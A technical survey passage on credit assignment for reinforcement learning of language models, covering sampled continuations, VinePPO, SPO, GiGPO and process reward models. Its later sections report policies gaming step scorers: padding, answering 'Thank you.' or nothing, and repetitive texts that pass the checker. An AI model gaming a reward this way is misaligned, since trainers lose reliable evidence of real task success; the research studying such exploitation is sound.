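6. Consider a value model that reasons in writing only when attempts are very expensive. At GenAC's full cost, the right side of the inequality is 3.8 for cheap attempts and still 1.7 for attempts that cost four times as much.

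## Measuring intermediate value by sampling continuations

A value model predicts the chance of success from an unfinished attempt. A trainer can also measure it directly, by returning to the intermediate state, letting the current policy finish the attempt $K$ times and taking the mean reward:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

Shan and colleagues used sampled continuations to check their value models, and other researchers use them to label training data for models that score individual steps. Sampled continuations can also replace the value model during training.

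The measurement is right on average for any state, even one very unlike the training data, and its only error is sampling noise. The difference $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the credit for a step, so the trainer can use λ = 0 without the bias that an inaccurate value model would add. The drawback is the compute needed to sample the continuations.

### How many continuations

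If the true value is $v$ and each reward is 0 or 1, measuring it with $K$ continuations gives a standard error of $\sqrt{v(1-v)/K}$. At $v = 0.5$, eight continuations give a standard error of about 0.18, and halving it takes four times as many.

A comparison between two states has noise from both. To tell apart two values near 0.5 that differ by 0.1, a trainer might want a standard error of 0.05 on the difference, which requires

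$$\frac{2 \times 0.25}{K} = 0.05^2, \qquad K = 200$$

from each state. A difference of 0.01 would take 20,000.

Eight continuations from each state are enough to find the mistake in the coat problem. The value falls from 0.8 to 0.2 at step 2, and the measured value also falls over 99% of the time. Credit for step 1 is harder to measure because it is only +0.3. With eight continuations from before the step and eight from after it, the measured credit has the wrong sign about 6% of the time and is exactly zero another 9% of the time.

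Training can tolerate much of this noise because it averages over many attempts. Continuations are worth sampling if they reduce noise more than extra attempts using the same computation would. The next table makes this comparison for attempts that begin with the good first step, with $K$ continuations after step 1 and $K$ after step 2. The starting value comes from seven other attempts, and the three steps have equal length. The computation figures use the operation counts from Shan and colleagues, in which generating a text takes a fifth of the operations needed to generate it, read it and train on it.

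| Continuations per point | Mean squared weight, all steps | Attempts RLOO needs for equal noise | Computation relative to RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RLOO) | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

By operation count, sampling two to four continuations per point is modestly more efficient here than running extra attempts, and sampling eight is equally efficient. But operation counts understate how long the method takes. A model generates one token at a time, which uses processors poorly, so generation often takes most of the total time in practice. If generation accounted for all of it, sampling four continuations per point would make each attempt take five times as long, and extra attempts would be the better choice.

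### The token bill

Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens and the trainer samples $K$ continuations from each of $m$ evenly spaced points. The average continuation has about $T/2$ tokens, so the extra text comes to $KmT/2$ tokens, or $Km/2$ times the length of the answer. The table shows the amount of extra text for one answer of 10,000 tokens with $K = 8$. The start and end of the answer need no extra continuations, because the group mean estimates the value at the start and the terminal reward gives the value at the end.

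| Distance between points | Points | Extra tokens | Multiple of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 9,999 | 400 million | 40,000 |
| 100 tokens | 99 | 4 million | 396 |
| 1,000 tokens | 9 | 360,000 | 36 |
| 2,500 tokens | 3 | 120,000 | 12 |

With 200 continuations at each of nine points, the multiple would be 900. If the distance between points stays fixed, an answer twice as long requires generating four times as many tokens, because there are twice as many points and each continuation is twice as long.

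A trainer can save most of this by choosing the points well. If the model writes a token with probability $p$, the value before it is an average over that token and the alternatives:

$$V(s) = p\,V(s') + (1-p)\,V_{\text{other}}, \qquad V(s') - V(s) = (1-p)\,\big(V(s') - V_{\text{other}}\big)$$

Values lie between 0 and 1, so the credit for the token can't exceed $1-p$ in size. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the value changes by at most 0.01, and detecting that change would take thousands of continuations. Measurement points belong between stretches of text that contain several uncertain tokens.

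### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024 preprint; ICML 2025) applied the direct method to language models. It keeps PPO's update but replaces the value network with sampling. The algorithm splits each solution into steps, at line breaks for example, and samples continuations from every boundary to measure the value there. Each token in a step then receives the measured value after the step minus the value before it. Restarting from a boundary is easy because the state is just text, which the model can read again.

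On grade-school and competition mathematics, *VinePPO* reports higher accuracy than PPO and the other methods in the comparison, in up to 3.0 times less wall-clock time. Sampling continuations makes each round of training longer, so the saving presumably comes from needing fewer rounds. The method also had higher test accuracy than the others at the same training accuracy, which suggests that better credit assignment helped it generalize beyond the training problems.

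Kazemnejad and colleagues also used continuations to check the predictions of PPO's value network. The predictions were often far from the measured values, and the network was barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps.

The later methods VC-PPO and VAPO improved on PPO with a standard value network, so a comparison with that baseline understates what PPO can do. The finding about ranking has held up better, since the ordinary value models that Shan and colleagues tested were also not far above chance.

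Answers have also become much longer. Sampling nine continuations from each line of a 500-line solution would generate about 2,250 times as much text as the solution itself. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) left VinePPO out of the long-reasoning comparison in *Segment Policy Optimization* because they considered it impractical there.

### Fewer measurements per answer

Segment Policy Optimization, or SPO, measures value at fewer points. It marks every token whose probability was below a threshold and cuts the text so that each segment contains the same number of marked tokens, usually five. It measures the value at each segment boundary by sampling nine continuations, and a segment's credit is the change in value from its start to its end. SPO applies this credit only to the marked tokens and leaves the rest out of the policy update.

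When Guo and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B, a small mathematics model, on grade-school problems, SPO gave higher accuracy than VinePPO and spent less time generating text. Accuracy was slightly higher with two marked tokens per segment than with five, and much lower with 100. Cutting at uncertain tokens also worked better than cutting at line breaks or at fixed lengths, and used fewer samples. So on short solutions, measuring value at a few points gives most of the benefit of measuring it at many.

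The restriction to uncertain tokens complicates the comparison with GRPO, because GRPO can use it too. The table shows test accuracy in percent for both methods, with and without the restriction.

| Credit | Update on all tokens | Update on uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Same for the whole attempt (GRPO) | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| Measured per segment (SPO) | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Credit measured from continuations adds 9.3 points when near-certain tokens are included but only 3.1 when they are left out. Leaving them out improves GRPO by 7.9 points and requires no continuations. Guo and colleagues suspect that this reduces overfitting. They had seen GRPO overfit, with the number of distinct answers still falling during training after validation accuracy had levelled off. A trainer should try leaving out these tokens first and then see how much continuations add.

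The restriction has a theoretical drawback because whether a token counts depends on which token the model chose, so a baseline no longer cancels out of the average update. When an attempt is already going well, GRPO's positive weight reinforces an unlikely token, and the likely alternative gets no matching update to offset it. Measured credit is safer in this respect because the value before the segment has already been subtracted.

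### Continuations that share their beginnings

VinePPO and the version of SPO described above use the continuations only to measure values. SPO's tree version also trains on them. In the experiments, the model wrote six opening segments for each prompt, extended each in six ways, and then completed each of those in six ways, for 216 finished attempts. A segment's value is the average reward of the finished attempts that include it, and its credit is that value minus the mean value of all the segments sampled from the same point.

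If the three levels have equal length, the tree uses as many tokens as 86 separate attempts, and every segment serves as training data. But in the short-answer tests, the first two levels covered only 30 tokens each, so the shared part was small.

Each opening segment is evaluated from 36 results, each middle segment from six, and each final segment from one, so the estimates are less precise at later levels. At the last level, each attempt is compared with a group baseline over six attempts, and every token from there to the end gets the same weight. With three levels, an answer of several thousand tokens has at most three different weights. One prompt also fills a large part of a batch, so Guo and colleagues spread its attempts over several rounds of training to limit overfitting.

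They compared the tree version with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, training first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then with 4,000. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, under three token limits at test time.

| Token limit in the test | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | SPO with a tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
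| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 when the model can write long enough to finish its answers. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reaching answers sooner, as Guo and colleagues also suggest. That is useful, but there is little sign that the model solves problems it could not solve before.

*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026) introduces TEMPO, a method that needs no extra sampling. TEMPO arranges the attempts that GRPO already samples into a tree, where attempts share a branch as long as their text is identical. It estimates the value of a beginning as the mean result of the attempts that share it, and uses changes in this value to adjust GRPO's weights.

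Suppose five of eight attempts at the coat problem start with "20% off 150 leaves 120". Four of these succeed, and the fifth makes the 10% mistake and fails. The other three attempts start badly and fail too. The estimated values along the attempt with the 10% mistake are 0.5, 0.8, 0 and 0, so its three steps get credits of +0.3, −0.8 and 0. The true credits were +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2. The tree identifies the good step and the mistake from eight attempts, but it can't show that the model sometimes recovers from the mistake, because only one attempt reached that state.

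This is also the method's main weakness. Once no other attempt shares the same tokens so far, an attempt's measured value equals its final result and can't change. Attempts seldom match word for word for long. If two attempts agree on each successive token with a probability of 0.9, they share nine tokens on average before they diverge. Tran and colleagues nonetheless report higher validation accuracy than PPO and GRPO on mathematical and medical questions, in comparable wall-clock time, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. This may be because early choices of approach matter enough that credit for the opening words helps.

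### States that recur in an environment

Agents revisit states much more often than writers repeat paragraphs. In a web shop, for example, an agent may return to the same page of search results several times. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) use these repetitions in GiGPO, which they present in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. They consider drawing new samples from every state too computationally demanding for agents, so they collect complete attempts, as GRPO does. They then find environment states that occur more than once and compare the actions taken there.

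For each visit, GiGPO computes the discounted return from that turn and subtracts the mean over all visits to the same state, optionally dividing by the standard deviation. It adds this step credit $A^S$ to the ordinary credit for the whole attempt, $A^E$, which *State2State* (2026) writes as

$$A = A^E + \omega\,A^S$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step credit. The lookup adds less than 0.002% to the training time. If an attempt visits a state that no other turn shares, the step credit there is zero and only the credit for the whole attempt remains.

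Feng and colleagues illustrate the comparison with two agents that start from the same page of search results. One opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. The other clicks on to the next page and never finds the right item. Suppose the purchase comes one turn after opening the right item and $\gamma = 0.95$.

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step credit |
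|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The actions are ranked correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. At $\gamma = 1$ the first two actions would tie, which would be fair if the agent can always go back, since the wrong click then only delays the agent. GiGPO therefore separates the two because its discount favors speed, and the same discount can penalize useful turns, as Ma and colleagues found on AppWorld.

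GiGPO also assumes that two visits to a state are comparable. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this explicit by describing the method with a function that checks whether two states mean the same thing. A page of search results looks the same whether or not the agent has already read that the first item is out of stock. It also looks the same on turns 3 and 48 of 50, though the chance of success is very different. If the function compares only the page, the step credit partly reflects what happened before the visit, but if it also compares the whole history, hardly any states match.

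Several methods from 2026 change how the comparison works, and *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three of them. SALT builds a graph of the attempts and distinguishes the steps they share from those where they diverge. ProxMO compares states that are close in meaning instead of identical, which provides more comparisons but relies on the measure of closeness. HCAPO has a model judge how useful each action was once the attempt is over. VICT itself ties credit to the individual checks in the program that verifies the result, and doesn't need matching states. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and WebShop (a simulated shopping site).

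| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 56.8 ± 3.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 65.0 ± 3.2 |
| SALT | 85.2 ± 2.5 | 74.7 ± 2.4 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 ± 4.1 | 68.5 ± 1.0 |
| VICT | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 81.7 ± 1.1 |

All four methods clearly outperform GRPO. GiGPO, SALT and HCAPO are too close to rank on ALFWorld, but SALT clearly outperforms GiGPO on WebShop. VICT's lead deserves some caution because Li and colleagues developed the method. Both environments are also small, with few distinct places, which suits state matching. An agent that edits software changes its environment with almost every action, so it will rarely see the same state twice.

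### A cheaper player for the continuations

A game environment can run quickly even when the language model is slow. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model took three to six seconds to choose one move. They therefore finish each game with random moves, which produces over 1,000 continuations in under three seconds in the number puzzle 2048.

The noise almost disappears, but the measurement is now of a state's value for a random player, which is useful only if states that are good for a random player are also good for the model. This is plausible in 2048, where every merge of tiles earns points and an open board helps any player. It is less plausible in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where random moves seldom solve the puzzle. Random continuations would be even less informative in a task with only a terminal reward, because nearly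 all of them would return 0. Random tokens would likewise almost never complete a mathematical proof.

In 2048, ten continuations per state did worse than using only the immediate reward, while 100 and 1,000 did better. In Sokoban, ten did better than 100 or 1,000. This may be because more continuations estimate more precisely how well each action does when followed by random play, which is a poor guide to Sokoban. Yu and colleagues instead argue that averaging over many failures dilutes the rare successes until all actions look alike. That seems less likely, because a larger sample doesn't shrink the true difference between two actions, and their method divides by the standard deviation, which scales small differences back up.

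The gains also transferred unevenly to a variant of 2048 with different tile numbers. When PPO followed initial training on worked examples, it scored 5,818 with the random-play values and 6,249 without them. When PPO started from the original model, it scored 2,229 with the values and 1,913 without them.

### When the environment cannot be reset

To sample continuations from an intermediate state, the trainer must be able to restore that state. For plain text, the trainer only has to feed the text up to that point to the model again. For an agent that repairs software, the trainer also has to restore the files and running programs, either from a copy saved at that turn or by repeating all the earlier commands.

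If the trainer reaches each branching point by repeating the earlier tool calls, a 64-turn attempt with nine evenly spaced branching points and four continuations from each requires about 1,150 repeated calls. Repeating the same commands may not recreate the same state, for example if a website has changed. Saved copies of the machine avoid the repetition, but they take up storage and don't capture anything outside the machine.

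Some actions can't be undone. An agent can't unsend an email or make a customer forget the last ten minutes of a conversation. A simulated conversation can restart from any point, but the values measured in it apply to real customers only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

GRPO, TEMPO and GiGPO require less because they never return to the middle of an attempt, but they still need several attempts from the same starting point. This is possible with a test account but usually not with a live customer. When each situation occurs only once, a trainer who wants to credit individual steps has to predict their value with a trained model or judge them from the record of the finished attempt.

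## Rewarding intermediate steps with a learned model

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of an attempt. A step here is a segment of reasoning, such as one line, unless the text names another unit. The trainer collects labels for the model once and can then score new attempts without sampling continuations from them. The scores often serve as extra rewards in training, so errors in them can change which behaviour earns the most reward, as well as add noise.

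### What a step score can mean

A score may predict whether the step is correct, how likely the attempt is to succeed after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. The table shows all three scores for the failed attempt at the coat problem, which now begins with an extra line that only repeats the question.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success after it | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
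| "The coat costs 150 euros" | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1. 20% off 150 leaves 120 | Yes | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2. A further 10% is 15 | No | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3. 120 − 15 = 105 | Unclear | 0 | −0.2 |

The opening line is correct but contributes nothing, and only the last column reflects that. Step 3 has no clear label for correctness, because the subtraction is right but one of the numbers in it is wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this difficulty by labelling only the position of the first wrong step. If $c_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is correct, training maximizes the probability of the labelled position $j$:

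$$p(j) = (1-c_j)\prod_{t<j} c_t$$

For the failed attempt, $c_1 = 0.95$ and $c_2 = 0.3$ give $p(2) = 0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$, regardless of step 3.

### Labels from people, continuations and outcomes

The early labels were human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) both used such labels. The second project produced PRM800K, a dataset that researchers still use to train models that score correctness.

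Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced the human raters with sampled continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to turn the continuations into a label. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, which estimates the chance of success. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, and is meant as a stand-in for correctness.

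Hard labels are a poor measure of a step's correctness when the model often recovers from its mistakes. After the 10% mistake in the coat problem, the chance of success is 0.2, so at least one of eight continuations succeeds 83% of the time and the mistake is labeled "correct". On a hard problem, a correct step can be labeled "incorrect". If the model succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time. Yuan and colleagues also say that soft labels underestimate the value on hard problems, but a soft label is right on average for the policy that generated the continuations. It is too low only as an estimate of a stronger policy's value or as a measure of correctness.

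Yuan and colleagues calculated that collecting labels from continuations and training on them took 38.8 times as many operations as training a model that scores only finished answers.

Final results alone can also supply the training signal. *FreePRM* (2025) describes OVM, a scorer that learns from final verdicts in the same way as an ordinary value model. Yuan and colleagues obtain step scores in a less obvious way. They score a finished answer $y$ by comparing its probability under two language models, one in training ($\pi_\phi$) and one fixed as a reference:

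$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until $r(y)$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score splits into one term per token, and the terms for a step add up to that step's *implicit process reward*. Let $q_t$ be the total over the first $t$ tokens. Then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\,\big]$$

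where the average is over the reference model's completions of the text so far. To see this, write each finished answer's probability ratio as the ratio for the beginning times the ratio for the rest. The ratio for the rest averages to 1 under the reference model, which leaves the ratio for the beginning.

Suppose the reference model solves the coat problem half the time, and training makes every successful attempt 1.8 times as probable and every failed attempt 0.2 times as probable. After step 1, 80% of completions succeed, so the ratio for the text so far is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.48. The ratio falls to 0.52 after the mistake and to 0.2 at the end.

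| Step | Implicit reward, divided by β | True credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 20% off 150 leaves 120 | +0.39 | +0.3 |
| 2. A further 10% is 15 | −1.05 | −0.6 |
| 3. 120 − 15 = 105 | −0.96 | −0.2 |

The signs are right and no step needed a label, though the logarithm exaggerates the blame for step 3. Yuan and colleagues call $q_t$ an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but the formula is exact for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it doesn't show that $r(y)$ predicts the checker's verdict. Their experiments are better evidence. They trained on 33,000 mathematics prompts with eight solutions each, and the resulting scores were more reliable for picking the best of several answers than those from their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the results further.

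PRIME (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines implicit rewards with the checker's verdict during reinforcement learning. It keeps retraining the scorer on the verdicts for new attempts, which, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), keeps the scorer calibrated to the current policy. The model card *Eurus 2 7B PRIME* reports an average of 48.9% on mathematics tests, up from 32.2% before reinforcement learning. This 16.7-point gain reflects the combined effect of the verdicts and the implicit rewards. Other researchers trained a model from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on outcome rewards alone and reached about 48%, although the recipes differed in more than the step rewards.

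### Why summed scores reward padding

Reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from a step to the end of the episode. If a scorer gives every plausible step 0.9, an attempt with ten such steps earns 9 and one with three earns 2.7. A reward of 1 for the correct answer raises the three-step attempt only to 3.7, so a wrong ten-step attempt still earns more than twice as much as a correct three-step one.

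In the coat problem, repeating "The coat costs 150 euros" ten times adds 10 to the total if the score measures correctness, 5 if it measures the chance of success, and 0 if it measures the change in that chance. Subtracting 1 from every score reverses the incentive, because each further step then lowers the total and the policy learns to write few steps. Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but a bad step then has little effect when most steps are good. For example, nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 still average 0.82.

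Scorers can also give longer steps higher scores. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened reasoning steps by duplicating text or having a language model reword them, without changing their meaning or correctness. The longer versions consistently scored higher. When the scorer chose among 16 answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, correcting for this bias raised average accuracy on two tests from 57.9% to 61.5% and made the chosen answers about 40% shorter. A simple length penalty raised accuracy only to 58.2%.

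### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, and let the potential be 0 once the episode has ended. Replace each reward $r_t$ with

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

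The theorem says that the policies that maximize the expected return are the same as before.

For the proof, discount the added terms back to step $t$ and sum them to the end of the episode. The intermediate potentials cancel, just as intermediate values do in a sum of temporal-difference errors, so

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^{T-t}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t) = -\Phi(s_t)$$

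The new return from step $t$ is therefore $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. The potential $\Phi(s_t)$ is fixed before the learner chooses its action, so subtracting it shifts the return of every action in that state by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of actions and every advantage unchanged. From a given starting state, the returns of all policies also shift by the same constant, so their ranking doesn't change either. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

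If $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is the value function, the shaped reward is the temporal-difference error. With a terminal reward $R$, the shaped return from step $t$ is then $R - V(s_t)$, the observed result minus the value baseline. This is the same weight that a value model gives at λ = 1.

| Step | Shaped reward | Shaped return from this step | Result minus value before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
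| 1 | +0.3 | 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |

If the scorer wrongly predicts 0.4 after step 1, the shaped rewards become −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, and the returns −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2. Each return is still the result minus a baseline, so the average update is correct. A policy can't gain by exploiting the errors of a scorer used this way. But this kind of shaping does nothing that a baseline couldn't. With GRPO it does even less, because shaping subtracts the same starting potential from the return of every attempt at a prompt, and subtracting the group mean cancels it.

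Three mistakes in code break the guarantee.

- The final potential isn't 0. If the scorer gives the finished answer "105 euros" a potential of 0.6 and the code leaves it there, the wrong answer earns 0.6. ProCredit deliberately leaves its final progress score in place, to pay for partial completion.
- The code keeps increases in potential and discards decreases. An agent can then delete a file and restore it repeatedly, earning a reward each time.
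- Each step receives only its own shaped reward, without the later ones. This is bootstrapping at λ = 0, so errors in the scorer bias the update.

### Progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure how much the step changes the chance of success, instead of the chance itself. Rewarding the chance itself credits a step with what earlier steps achieved. In one of their illustrations, a search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest chance of success retains a step that lowered the chance by 0.05 and discards one that raised it by 0.20 from a lower starting chance.

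Rewarding levels also failed in training. The policy learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which earned a reward because a strong model could still solve the problem afterwards. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form, the trained model wrote the right formula but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Setlur and colleagues point out that rewarding level or change would give the same update if the update averaged over every possible step. They attribute the better results from rewarding change to its lower variance when steps are sampled.

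Their less obvious recommendation is to measure the change under a different policy, which they call the *prover*. Let $\pi$ be the policy in training and $\mu$ the prover. Each step receives the weight

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the progress reward. If the prover is the policy itself, the average update is $1+\alpha$ times the ordinary policy gradient, because $Q^\pi$ and $A^\pi$ differ only by a baseline. Setlur and colleagues use this to argue that VinePPO, which measures advantages under its own policy, has little to gain. The averages are indeed equal, but VinePPO's purpose is to reduce noise, which the argument leaves out.

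The prover's influence depends on crediting each step with only its own change in the prover's chance of success. Summing the changes from the current state to the end of the attempt would again give just the outcome minus a baseline, which is the prover's chance of success at that state. The method therefore bootstraps with another policy's values, which introduces some bias in exchange for a signal on problems that the current policy almost never solves.

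One simple prover makes $K$ attempts from the current state and succeeds if any attempt succeeds. If the policy's chance of success from that state is $v$, the prover's is $1-(1-v)^K$. The table shows how much a good step and a mistake each change the prover's chance of success, on the coat problem and on a much harder one.

| Problem and step | Policy itself | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
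| Coat problem, good step (0.5 to 0.8) | +0.30 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Coat problem, mistake (0.8 to 0.2) | −0.60 | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| Hard problem, good step (0.05 to 0.08) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Hard problem, mistake (0.08 to 0.02) | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.45 |

On the hard problem, the prover enlarges differences that are barely visible in the policy's own success rate. On the coat problem, a strong prover recovers from the mistake, so its success rate no longer reveals it. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a good prover is neither much weaker nor much stronger than the policy.

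They support this with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the improvement from one update. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's advantages and with their agreement with the policy's own. It cannot be right as stated. Suppose two equally likely steps have advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 under the policy but −0.2 and +0.2 under the prover. With $\alpha = 1$ the combined weights favour the worse step, yet the variance of 0.04 and the agreement of −0.02 add up to a positive bound. The proof loses a minus sign where it compares the policy before and after the update. For small learning rates, the improvement in a state is instead proportional to

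$$\mathrm{Var}[A^\pi] + \alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}[A^\pi, A^\mu]$$

The practical advice still mostly holds, since the covariance is large only if the prover's advantages vary and are higher for better steps. But where the policy's own chance of success is the same whichever step it takes, both terms are 0. Any benefit then comes later, once the policy reaches states from which it can succeed.

In experiments with the language models Gemma 2B and 9B on competition mathematics, training with progress rewards gave a final accuracy more than 7 points higher than training on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth as many iterations. The policies trained with progress rewards also solved more problems at least once within 128 attempts. The original 2B model was the best prover for both policies, even though both soon outperformed it during training.

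The saving in iterations leaves out the compute needed to build the scorer. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues trained it on more than 300,000 partial solutions and estimated the value of each from 20 continuations, about six million continuations in all. The 2B model's whole training run used 320,000 attempts. A trainer can reuse the scorer, but its labels become less relevant as the policy changes. The answers were also at most 512 tokens long.

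### Scoring by the worst step

Process reward models have a better record at ranking finished answers than at training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 answers to each competition problem. The chosen answer was correct on 62.6% of problems, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer. Ranking usually scores an answer by its lowest-scoring step, whereas training adds up the step scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the exploitation of the reward model during training to this mismatch, and their method, PURE, uses the minimum for both.

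Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score. PURE gives every step up to $w$ a return equal to that score, and every later step a return of 0. In practice it multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is large for low scores, and then sums as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\;r_i$$

As $\tau$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues used $\tau = 0.1$.

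If a scorer gives the steps of the coat attempt +0.8, −0.9 and −0.3, summing produces returns of −0.4, −1.2 and −0.3, while the minimum rule produces −0.9, −0.9 and 0. Under the minimum rule, extra high-scoring steps no longer raise the return. But the good first step is now penalized as much as the mistake, as it is under uniform credit, so PURE's main contribution is to remove the incentive for padding.

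With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The minimum rule kept training stable for over 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests at the best saved checkpoint. Training for the last column used step scores on all problems and verified answers on a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training (%) | Verified answers only (%) | Step scores only (%) | Step scores and 10% verified (%) |
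|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the verified-only run's accuracy on MATH-500, again not counting the scorer's compute. The five-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, where the combined method solved 33 of 40 problems and the verified-only method solved 24. Across the other four tests, the lead is 0.6 points. The combined method still leads by about 3.5 points on the other two models when AMC is excluded, so the benefit of combining the signals is probably real but smaller than the headline figure.

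### How policies exploit a step scorer

Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of exploitation. In one, which occurred when step scores were summed, the policy wrote introductory remarks about how to approach the problem and never solved it, because those remarks scored higher than the solution steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the general weakness behind this, which is that a few high-scoring steps can compensate for wrong ones.

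The policy also learned to put its entire answer into one step, because the baseline subtracted the group's average score once for every remaining step. If that average is 0.1, an attempt with ten steps loses 1.0 and an attempt with one step loses 0.1. This is not a valid baseline, because the number of remaining steps depends on what the policy does next. Cheng and colleagues fixed this problem by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length instead of the attempt's own length.

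In the most extreme cases, the policy answered a mathematics problem with "Thank you." or with nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless opening without information that the answer ends there. The minimum rule may also encourage shorter answers. If each step independently has a 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has a 65% chance of containing at least one, so attempting fewer steps reduces the risk. Every run that used step scores alone eventually ended this way. In the main run, step scores rose sharply at training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell.

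Combining step scores with verified answers does not completely remove the danger. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in such a run, it collapsed at training step 365. Four training steps earlier, the policy had begun to produce long, repetitive texts, which the checker passed because they ended in the right answer. Scoring these texts as failures hardly helped, because the policy produced forms of repetition that the filter missed.

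### Step rewards for agents

Two methods from 2025, both called AgentPRM, apply process reward models to agents and treat each turn as a step. According to *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Xi and colleagues use temporal differences to train their scorer to judge both an action's promise and its progress, which correspond to the level of estimated value and the change in it. Choudhury builds the training targets from sampled continuations and uses them in an actor-critic method.

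Wang and colleagues' own method, Self-Guide, uses the agent itself as the scorer. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of how the attempt is going. The training code converts a positive assessment to +0.1, a neutral one to 0 and a negative one to −0.1, and adds the sum of these values to the final reward. The sum is not potential-based, so the code fades it in between training steps 40 and 50 and out between steps 70 and 80.

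The table shows success rates in percent. ScienceWorld is a simulated laboratory, and the other two environments are the household tasks and shopping site that GiGPO was tested on.

| Model and environment | GRPO | With written assessments | With assessments also used as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 81.3 | 89.8 |
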